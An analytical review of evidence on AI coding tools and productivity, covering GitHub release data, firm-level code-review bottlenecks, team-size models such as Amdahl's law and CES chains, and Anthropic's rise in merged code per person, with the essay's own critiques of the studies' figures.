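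The paper's comparison of effort cannot be right. It reports 2.2 hours of work per "complexity point", the bank's measure of how much a feature involves, down from 8.93 hours. At 2.2 hours per point, the project's 890 points would have taken 218 hours a week for nine weeks, but a week has only 168 hours. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.2 points per hour, which implies a plausible 45-hour week. The staffing and calendar figures are therefore more reliable.

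Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the gain to fewer handoffs, since questions that used to wait days for a meeting with a specialist now took minutes. Faster coding alone probably did not halve the schedule. Brooks's rule of thumb gave coding only a sixth of a project's time, so even instant coding would have saved no more than that. Steps that still depended on other people did not get faster. The engineer's measured output per hour rose fivefold between the first and third sprints, partly because the later tasks scored more points, but the average lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days because work had to wait for testing windows and accessibility checks.

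One case can show that such a saving is possible, but not how often a company could repeat it. The engineer was also one of the paper's authors, had worked at the bank for four years and knew this kind of product well. No one did the same job alone without AI, so the case cannot separate the agents' help from the benefit of having no teammates to coordinate with. Vilas Boas and colleagues say that extra people remain valuable when the field is unfamiliar or the goals are uncertain. They also suspect that two engineers sharing a part-time product strategist would work better in the long run, because a project with one engineer stops when that person leaves, but they did not test this. The case therefore gives only one point on the returns curve, which is little evidence of the curve's shape.

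### The novelty-bottleneck model

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes a model of the whole curve. A task consists of E decisions. In a share ν of them (the Greek letter nu), the AI cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to decide. The person also spends some effort per decision on checking the AI's output (c_v), correcting its errors (c_c) and dividing the task into pieces (c_d). Total human effort is then

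H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

Doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort it takes, however good the AI is. A better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but never below ν, the share of decisions that are novel. In one of Liang's simulations, with ν at 0.3, a more capable agent cut that effort from 0.84 to 0.36. If a person working without AI spends one unit of effort on each decision, the uplift cannot exceed 1/ν, or about 3.3x here. This is Amdahl's law, with novel decisions as the part that AI cannot speed up.

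Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is built into the assumptions. If agents could learn a person's preferences during a task, ν would fall as the work went on, and human effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang also expects ν to shrink over the years as AI learns to handle decisions that are novel today, which would raise the ceiling on uplift.

For a team of n people, the model gives the time to finish the task as

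T = c·E/n + β·n + γ·τ·n

Here c is the human work per decision, β is the time spent coordinating with each additional colleague, and τ is the factor by which AI multiplies each person's output. The last term is the time spent fitting everyone's output together, which rises with τ. The team finishes soonest when n = √[c·E/(β + γ·τ)]. For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang puts the best team size at 100 people without AI, and at 18 with agents that make each person ten times as productive. The best size falls because there is less human work to share out and each person produces more for colleagues to integrate.

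The next table applies the formula and Liang's constants to teams of a fixed size.

| People | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,001 | 502 | 10x |
| 10 | 505 | 65 | 7.8x |
| 50 | 125 | 85 | 1.5x |
| 100 | 100 | 155 | 0.6x |

AI makes one person ten times as fast but slows down a team of 100. If each organisation picks its best size, the one with AI finishes in 55 units of time rather than 100, which is only 1.8 times as fast. But it uses 18 people rather than 100, so it needs only a tenth of the staff time. The bank's project was similar, with an eightfold saving in labour and a twofold saving in time against the plan.

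The constants are illustrative, and the result for large teams depends heavily on the assumption that AI multiplies the output people have to integrate but does not help them integrate it. If integration overhead is instead 0.1 per person both with and without AI, the speed-up still falls with team size, but a team of 50 is 3.3 times as fast with AI and a team of 100 is 1.7 times as fast.

In the table, the task also stays the same size as the team grows. If the task were 100 times as large, a team of 100 would be 7.8 times as fast with AI, the same gain a team of 10 gets on the original task. The model therefore predicts saturation when a company adds people to one job, but not when it takes on more work as it grows.

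### AI gains by team size

The most direct test of whether gains shrink with scale would compare AI's effect in teams or firms of different sizes, but published evidence of this kind appears to be thin. Vilas Boas and colleagues leave even a comparison of one-, two- and three-person squads to future work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of developers at a single company, found no clear difference in the gain between levels of seniority, but the gain was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in old ones. More people may have worked on the old code, so this difference could reflect coordination overhead. It could equally mean that AI struggles with outdated or poorly documented code.

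AI also seems to change how many people work together. A literature review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), describes a study by Hoffmann and colleagues that compared 187,489 GitHub developers on either side of a cut-off for free access to the AI coding assistant Copilot. Access raised the share of activity devoted to coding by 5.4 percentage points, lowered the share devoted to project management by 10 points and cut the number of collaborators by 79%. If the developers who gain most from AI also move into smaller groups, small groups will show larger gains even if group size itself makes no difference.

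To avoid this problem, a company would have to fix the size of its teams before randomly choosing which ones get AI. It would also need some very large teams. In Liang's example, the speed-up falls only from 10x to 7.8x between one person and ten, which a study of ordinary software teams could easily miss. The steep drop comes between 10 and 50 people working on the same product, and few companies have enough groups of that size to run such a trial.

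## 100,000 GitHub developers: from code written to software released

Randomised trials seldom measure whether a gain in coding leads to more finished software. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most open-source projects keep their code, has public records of each stage from writing code to releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined these records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its AI coding tools. Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by up to 180% after developers adopted AI. The number of projects they worked on rose by about 50%, and the number of releases by about 30%. New apps also became more common in app stores, but their total downloads did not rise to match.

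### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, which is all that GitHub Copilot did in 2022. Interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, take on a whole task and return a pull request.

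Demirer and colleagues dated each adoption from subscription and usage data or from traces in public code, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier and had a similar number of recent commits. They used the earlier year because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption, and subtracted the match's figure from the adopter's. Autonomous agents wrote nothing before adoption, so the researchers compared their output with the developer's own earlier output.

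The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% (194 to 263) | +741% (704 to 779) | +658% (512 to 805) |
| Files changed | +51% (42 to 60) | +187% (179 to 195) | +52% (45 to 60) |
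| Commits | +36% (30 to 42) | +109% (104 to 114) | +34% (29 to 38) |
| Pull requests | +11% (6 to 16) | +65% (61 to 70) | +72% (61 to 83) |
| Projects worked on | +14% (10 to 17) | +25% (24 to 27) | +14% (13 to 15) |
| Releases | +10% (2 to 18) | +20% (15 to 25) | not estimated |

Each headline figure is the sum of its row. The sum for releases has only two terms because each release belongs to a whole project, so the researchers could not divide it between human and agent commits. Some of the people counted in the 20% figure for interactive agents also used autonomous agents, so that figure probably already includes some of the autonomous agents' contribution.

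These are averages of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by only 12% among the top tenth of developers by previous commits. Among the top tenth by previous releases, releases did not change measurably (−1%, give or take 4 points). Total output therefore rose by much less than these averages.

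### The pass-through elasticity

By simple division, a sixth of the gain in commits reached releases. To extrapolate to larger gains, it is more useful to know the percentage rise in releases for each 1% rise in commits. This pass-through elasticity is

ln(1.3) / ln(2.8) ≈ 0.25

If the elasticity stayed constant, ten times the coding activity would give about 1.8 times the releases, and a hundred times the activity about 3.2 times. Leaving out the commits of autonomous agents, since there is no separate release estimate for them, raises the elasticity to 0.30 and the prediction for a tenfold increase in activity to 2.0 times the releases.

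The elasticity stays constant under a power law and falls towards zero under a ceiling. It is 0.32 for autocomplete, which has the smaller gain in commits, and 0.25 for interactive agents. This fall is consistent with a ceiling, but the 95% intervals are roughly 0.07 to 0.56 for autocomplete and 0.19 to 0.31 for interactive agents, so the data are compatible with a constant elasticity, a steep fall or a rise.

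The two curves also predict nearly the same result for autocomplete. A power law fitted to the interactive agents' figures predicts an 8.0% rise in releases, and Amdahl's law fitted to the same figures predicts 9.3%. The measured gain was 10.2%, with an interval 16 percentage points wide. Only 3,522 autocomplete adopters had the release history needed for this estimate, and it would take about 35 times as many to tell the two predictions apart. The predictions differ more at ten times the commits, where Amdahl's law would give 1.4 times the releases and the power law 1.8 times.

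A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), interprets the figures as evidence for Amdahl's law. It calculates that AI can speed up 35% of the work with autocomplete, 32% with interactive agents and 36% with autonomous agents. If the share stayed at 35%, releases could reach at most 1.53 times their old level, however fast coding became. But the 36% isn't a separate measurement, because it is based on the summed gains of all the tools. The other two estimates are so imprecise that they could easily agree by chance. Allowing for sampling error, the autocomplete share could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

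Individual products also differ from one another much more than the curves do. Among Codex users, the commits they wrote themselves rose by 94%, but releases rose by only 0.2% (interval −8% to 9%). Among users of GitHub's own autonomous agent, commits rose by 83% and releases by 38%. Demirer and colleagues warn that different kinds of people may have chosen different tools, and that problem also affects the comparison between generations.

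Even precise estimates for each generation would not settle the question, because a new generation does different work as well as more of it. Following one group of users while a single tool improved would give better evidence, and the paper does this for people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch. The gain in their commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but the paper doesn't give the matching figures for software releases.

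### A chain of stages that each need human effort

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each stage after the first, people combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, for instance by reviewing it or deciding how the pieces fit together. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by G, it multiplies the output of the next by

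G′ = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), a CES function with ρ defined as before

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the material it receives, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and human effort. The researchers chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. (That σ equals the pass-through elasticity is a coincidence. The pass-through elasticity compares commits with releases, while σ describes how the inputs combine within a single stage.)

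With σ below 1, the model puts a ceiling on the gains from writing more code. In the model, autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code leads to gains of 54% in files, 30% in commits and 9% in releases, close to what the study measured. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, so according to the model, the autocomplete of 2022 had already produced nearly all the extra releases that a tool for writing lines of code could.

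Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents' help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests, which reduces how much of the gain is lost to human bottlenecks. If so, each generation of tools would have its own ceiling, higher than the last, and together they could be mistaken for a power law.

The height of these ceilings depends on the assumption that human effort at every later stage stays fixed, so nobody who saves time on coding spends it on reviewing or releasing. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification. Under this assumption, a single stage with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25 has a ceiling of 1.6 times the original output. In Kwa's formula, people can move their time to where it is most useful, and the same values give a ceiling of 6.3 times. In an interview with Eastwood in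 *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends such a shift, with smaller coding teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

The estimate of σ also depends almost entirely on the step from lines of code to files, where most of autocomplete's gain disappears. If the fit starts from files, a Cobb-Douglas chain with no ceiling matches the remaining four stages as well as the chain with σ at 0.25. Lines of code are the least reliable of the six measures, since they can more than double without much else changing. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its parameters only suggestive.

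### Busy developers and unfinished projects

*Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* warns that early adopters tend to be more motivated and comfortable with new tools, and are often already high performers. Demirer and colleagues remove part of this problem by comparing each adopter with their own past. Their data also include enthusiasts of the kind who dropped out of METR's trials. But people may start using a tool just as they enter a busy period, and their output would then rise even if the tool did nothing.

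To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to developers who began using Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run the same way on any computer. Their commits rose by 23% and their releases by 12% (interval 3% to 22%). The paper describes the Docker effects as much smaller than those of AI at every stage, which is true for interactive agents but not for autocomplete. Autocomplete had smaller gains than Docker in files, pull requests and releases. AI may therefore account for little or none of autocomplete's 10% gain in releases, which leaves only one usable point on the curve.

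Subtracting the Docker figures from those for interactive agents leaves 86% more commits and 8% more releases, an elasticity of 0.12. At that elasticity, ten times the commits would give only 1.3 times the releases. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Docker may itself make developers more productive. The 8% figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from about −3% to 18%.

Slow projects bias the elasticity in the other direction. Commits jump as soon as developers adopt an agent, while releases build up gradually, and the study follows people for only 30 weeks. The main estimates also include only people who adopted an agent by early September 2025, because later adopters had not reached their 21st week when the analysis stopped in early February 2026. The results therefore describe early users of agents that have since improved a great deal.

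### What counts as a release

For each developer, the study counts the projects that published a release in a given week, out of those the developer committed to in the past twelve weeks. A developer who contributes to more projects gets a higher count even if none of those projects releases more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects per developer by 25%, slightly more than they raised releases, so the increase in projects alone could account for the whole gain in releases.

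Other features of the measure could hide gains. A minor bug fix and a complete rewrite each count as one release, so the figures don't capture any increase in how much each release contains. The release estimates also leave out anyone who had no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. These people account for nearly nine in ten adoptions of agents, and they include some who went on to ship their first product with AI's help. The commit estimates cover almost everyone, so the elasticity compares two largely different groups of developers.

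Developers are also moving towards smaller, more frequent commits and away from big quarterly releases, according to GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*. Because the matched developers come from a year earlier, some of this general change may appear in the results as an effect of AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the average commit did not get shorter after adoption, so people were probably not just splitting the same work into smaller commits. They report no similar check on the size of releases.

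### More apps, but no more downloads

App stores provide data on finished products that doesn't depend on GitHub. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

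Other counts of new apps in Apple's store show a rise at about the same time. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reports an increase from 448,000 new apps in 2024 to 557,000 in 2025. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing 84% more new apps in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI may not be the only cause. Appfigures also points to app makers who learned to find customers through TikTok and Instagram, which would have drawn more people into the business even without AI.

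Demirer and colleagues then measured the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and user ratings on Apple's store, which does not publish downloads. Total use was flat or falling in all three stores. During 2025, the share of new apps with almost no audience grew from 79% to 86% on Apple's store (fewer than ten ratings) and from 18% to 31% on Chrome (fewer than ten downloads).

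The researchers conclude from this that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit, even for specialised needs. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still find one each month. Some users may also have switched to a new app that suits them better, a benefit that would not raise total downloads. Three months is also a short time for a new product to become known.

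Flat downloads could mean that the additional apps are poor, perhaps because AI has made coding easier but not testing or polishing. They could also mean that people have limited time for apps, so new ones compete for the same attention. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. Better tools for the later stages of development could fix poor quality, but if attention is the limit, total use would stay flat even if AI did every step perfectly.

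## Code review at 718 firms, and a firm that ordered output doubled

Gains from AI can be lost in code review, one of the stages between writing code and releasing it. Two 2026 studies of this stage inside companies seem at first to disagree. In one, coding agents led to much more code but little extra finished work across hundreds of firms. In the other, at a company whose management had ordered output doubled, pull requests per developer doubled, while the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half.

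### Comparing early and late adopters

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million work events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data also show when each firm began using GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

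Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January 2025 and a similar firm adopts them a year later. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm during 2025 and by 7% at the second, the 7% presumably reflects conditions that affected both, and the other 23 percentage points are the estimated effect of agents. The design is staggered because firms adopt at different dates, and each can serve as a comparison until it adopts agents. The estimate is right only if both firms would otherwise have grown at the same pace. It would be too high if firms tended to buy agents just as they were expanding. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, which has little to do with growth.

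Coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a developer works, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%. Only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised the same three measures by 30%, 20% and 23%, all statistically significant. These averages include people at adopting firms who rarely or never used the tools, so the gain for regular users was probably larger.

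Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues and completed epics in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. An issue is resolved once its code is in use, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted assistants or agents, and for agents the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Engineers could have been finishing bigger issues instead of more of them, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change. Firms did not clearly cut staff either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, though a fall of up to 13.8% in the employment of engineers remains possible.

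A limit of 12% is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it sounds. If finished work rose with pull requests the way releases did among users of interactive agents in the GitHub study, a 23% rise in pull requests would bring about 8% more finished work, well within the range Chen and Stratton's August results allow. Those results therefore fit a power law with no ceiling about as well as they fit no gain at all.

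Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, adding data up to August 2026. The new sample has 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that resolved issues now rise by 13.7% after firms adopt agents, slightly more than in the August version. Chen and Stratton call this result borderline. The table compares the two versions. Its August figures for review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, and its November figures from Woodruff.

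| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | not significant | +14% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The later data include newer agents, which may explain the larger effects, but the set of firms also changed. A power law and Amdahl's law can both reproduce the November figures. The fitted power law has a pass-through elasticity of 0.42, while the fitted Amdahl's law has a ceiling of 1.85 times the original output. If pull requests rose tenfold, the power law would predict 2.6 times as much finished work and Amdahl's law 1.7 times, but the firms in the study are far from a tenfold rise.

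### How review can absorb the extra code

In the August version, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so longer submissions alone don't explain the rise. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can affect both how much code people submit and how good it is. Reviews increase when people submit more code, and also when the code is worse, because each change then needs more reviews.

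A small example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. A team's reviewers have 120 hours a week, and each review takes an hour. Before AI, developers submit 80 new changes a week. Reviewers send back a fifth of what they see, and the developers fix it and resubmit it, so a change needs 1.25 reviews on average. If N is the number of new changes a week, H the reviewers' hours, t the hours per review and p the share sent back each time, the team finishes

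min[N, H(1 − p)/t] changes a week

AI then raises the number of new changes to 100. The columns differ in how often reviewers send the code back.

| | Before AI | AI, a fifth sent back | AI, a third sent back | AI, two-fifths sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New changes a week | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviews per change | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Review hours needed | 100 | 125 | 150 | 167 |
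| Changes finished a week | 80 | 96 | 80 | 72 |

If the code is as good as before, output rises by 20% and then levels off, because reviewers can finish only 96 changes a week and any further code lengthens the queue. If reviewers send back a third of the code, they can finish only 80 changes a week, the same as the team finished without AI. The backlog then grows by 20 changes a week, so after ten weeks a new change waits two and a half weeks for review. If reviewers send back two-fifths, the team finishes less than it did without AI.

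Pipeline Mag concludes that adding reviewers may be the wrong remedy if the cause is poor drafts. In the example, however, extra reviewers help whatever the cause. With 150 review hours instead of 120, the team could finish all 100 changes even if a third were sent back. The drawback is that each finished change would need a fifth more review time for as long as the AI's drafts stayed that unreliable.

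Slower reviews don't prove that a firm has reached its ceiling, because queues lengthen well before reviewers run out of time. In the standard formula for a single reviewer and work that arrives at random, the average time from submission to the end of a review is

t / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

A reviewer who is busy 83% of the time takes six hours to return a one-hour review, and one who is busy 89% of the time takes nine. So about 7% more work adds 50% to the delay, roughly the increase Chen and Stratton found, even though the reviewer still completes every review. Longer waits explain only part of the increase at the firms in their study. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that the review itself took 58.5% longer.

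Stricter rules may also explain part of the slowdown. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer whose company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits had caused outages. Only one senior colleague on the engineer's project could approve changes, and that colleague had time to look at the engineer's work about once a week. Reviewers under such rules might request more changes even if the code were no worse than before. According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Reviewers may have caught the extra faults, or there may have been few to catch.

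### Doubling pull requests by order

The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* sells online software for customer support and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set them the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. Hao He and colleagues analysed its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They regard the results as an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the company were so favourable.

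Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers used the same kind of design as Chen and Stratton but compared developers instead of firms. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have contributed to this too, for instance through better models or automated reviewers, so its full effect is between 1.5x and 2.09x.

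Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods designed for staggered adoption give average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. consider these estimates too low, because both methods attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to the tools.

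The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. The researchers had no data on issues, so they cannot tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

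The company also had more developers by the end, and its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the change was in how the company reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
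| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold. The number with a human comment grew about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

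If the company had insisted on human comments for 39% of pull requests, as before, and its reviewers could not have commented on more than they did, pull requests per developer could have risen by only about 13%. This is a rough calculation, because reviewers might have managed more if the company had required it. But it suggests that review would have kept the company far below its target if the rules had stayed the same.

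Following the order took extra time and money. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If the extra spending caused the whole rise in pull requests, each doubling of spending brought about 13% more of them. Returns diminished steeply, but two data points aren't enough to tell whether they were approaching a ceiling. Part of the rise in spending reflects a switch from Cursor, which the company dropped in February and whose cost these figures leave out.

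The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence against slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The researchers also had no data on outages.

The two studies also measure different things, and doubling pull requests may not have doubled finished work at this company. At the elasticity of 0.42 from Chen and Stratton's revised figures, 2.09 times as many pull requests would produce about 36% more finished work. Their firms and this one could therefore lie on the same curve, even though the company's chart shows output doubling.

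### Whether the limit is fixed or temporary

A company can raise the limit by changing which code needs a human reviewer, and many seem to be doing so without much planning. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written, but only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck.

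*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar drift in public code from AI developers, based on open-source projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

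Automated review could raise the limit without leaving code unchecked, if the automated reviewers are good enough. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. At the company that ordered output doubled, they appeared on 84%. Most firms could therefore automate much more of their reviewing with existing tools. It is less clear how many faults the tools would miss, particularly when the model that wrote the code also checks it and may overlook its own mistakes.

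Some of the limit may also disappear as firms reorganise. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% after adopting agents and increased review labour by 43.4%. The 13.7% gain in resolved issues includes the benefit of that shift. On these figures, each resolved issue took about a third less coding labour but a quarter more review labour. A firm cannot move just anyone into review, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. New reviewers must learn it first, like the new programmers in Brooks's example. Such changes take time, and the company that ordered output doubled needed ten months to approach its target.

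Eastwood reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks eventually. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its present level. Nearly all of the difference between these outcomes depends on the speed of review, which firms have only recently had much reason to improve. The simulation doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

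### When people misjudge the AI

Even with enough reviewers, a team can gain less from a better AI if people check its work too little or too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers with limited time who decide how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a stronger AI always raises total output, because they can safely spend less time on each project and take on more. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a stronger AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

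A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows both errors. A developer has 40 hours a week. Directing an agent through one change takes an hour, and checking the result takes another. Checking catches nine faults in ten. Each faulty change that gets through cancels the value of two good ones, so the week's value is the number of good changes minus twice the number of faulty ones that get through.

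| Agent's code is right | Value if the developer checks everything | Value if the developer checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 17.6 | −8 |
| 80% of the time | 18.8 | 16 |
| 90% of the time | 19.4 | 28 |

With the weakest agent, the developer should check everything. Suppose a new version is right 80% of the time and the developer, impressed, stops checking. The week's value falls from 17.6 to 16, although the agent has improved. A cautious developer who still checks everything when the agent reaches 90% gets 19.4 instead of 28, and might conclude that better agents no longer help. The cautious developer's output, plotted against the agent's accuracy, would almost level off, even though the developer could raise it by nearly half by working differently.

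At the company that doubled its pull requests, reviewers comment on a much smaller share of the code than before. This could be sensible or a mistake, depending on whether the code and the automated reviews have become reliable enough. The share of changes that are later reversed has stayed flat, but that measure is too coarse to show which is true.

Qi and Wang consider two remedies. One is to correct workers' beliefs about what the AI can do, which helps most when they trust it too much. When workers trust it too little, correction can lower a firm's profit, because the firm pays for the AI on every project and may gain from workers who take on fewer projects with more care. The other remedy is to charge workers for part of the AI's cost so they use it more selectively. Charging them the full cost can raise profit while AI is cheap, but as it becomes more expensive, the firm has to cover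 more of the cost or workers will stop using it.

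## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person

Code per person has risen much more at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, than at the company that ordered output doubled. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code merged per contributor per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent at the start of 2025.

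Three points are too few to show much about the shape of the curve. Growth slowed from 2.3-fold in one quarter to 1.4-fold in the next. A logistic curve drawn through all three points levels off just below 9, while an exponential fitted to the same points reaches about 28 by the last quarter of 2026. Part of the slowdown may not be real, since the latest figure probably covers only the first half of its quarter.

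The points also don't line up neatly with new models. Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, on 24 February. If that model alone had caused the jump to 5.8, they would have had to merge code at almost 11 times the old rate for the rest of the quarter, which is a higher rate than they reached in the next quarter.

The figure is an average, calculated by dividing total code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so it may not describe the typical engineer. It also counts lines, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count.

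### Inferring researchers' output from their code

In an analysis from July 2026, Kwa estimates how much the extra code raised researchers' total output, which also includes ideas, experiments and writing. The answer is a serial labour acceleration, written U as before, and it assumes that AI helps only with coding. The CES formula gives U from g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Anthropic has not published g. What it has published is M, the factor by which code per person rose, and the two differ if researchers now spend more or less of their time coding:

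M = g × (share of time spent coding now / share before AI)

If researchers divide their time in the best way, the ratio of the two shares is (g/U)^(σ−1), so

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

If M is 8 and coding took up half of the pre-AI day (β = 0.5), each value of σ determines g and U. The last column of the table shows the ceiling on U for each σ, however fast coding becomes.

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time coding now | Researcher uplift (U) | Ceiling on U |
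|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | none |

The uplift stays close to 2.8 for σ between 0.5 and 2. At σ = 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers cut coding to a sixth of their day and spend the saved hours on everything else. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code 23 times as fast. At σ = 2, code easily replaces other work, so researchers spend most of their day coding and need to produce only 4.8 times as much code per hour. The total uplift is similar in both cases because the coding speed-up is larger when it matters less.

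How well the two effects cancel depends on M. Near σ = 1,

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(σ − 1)

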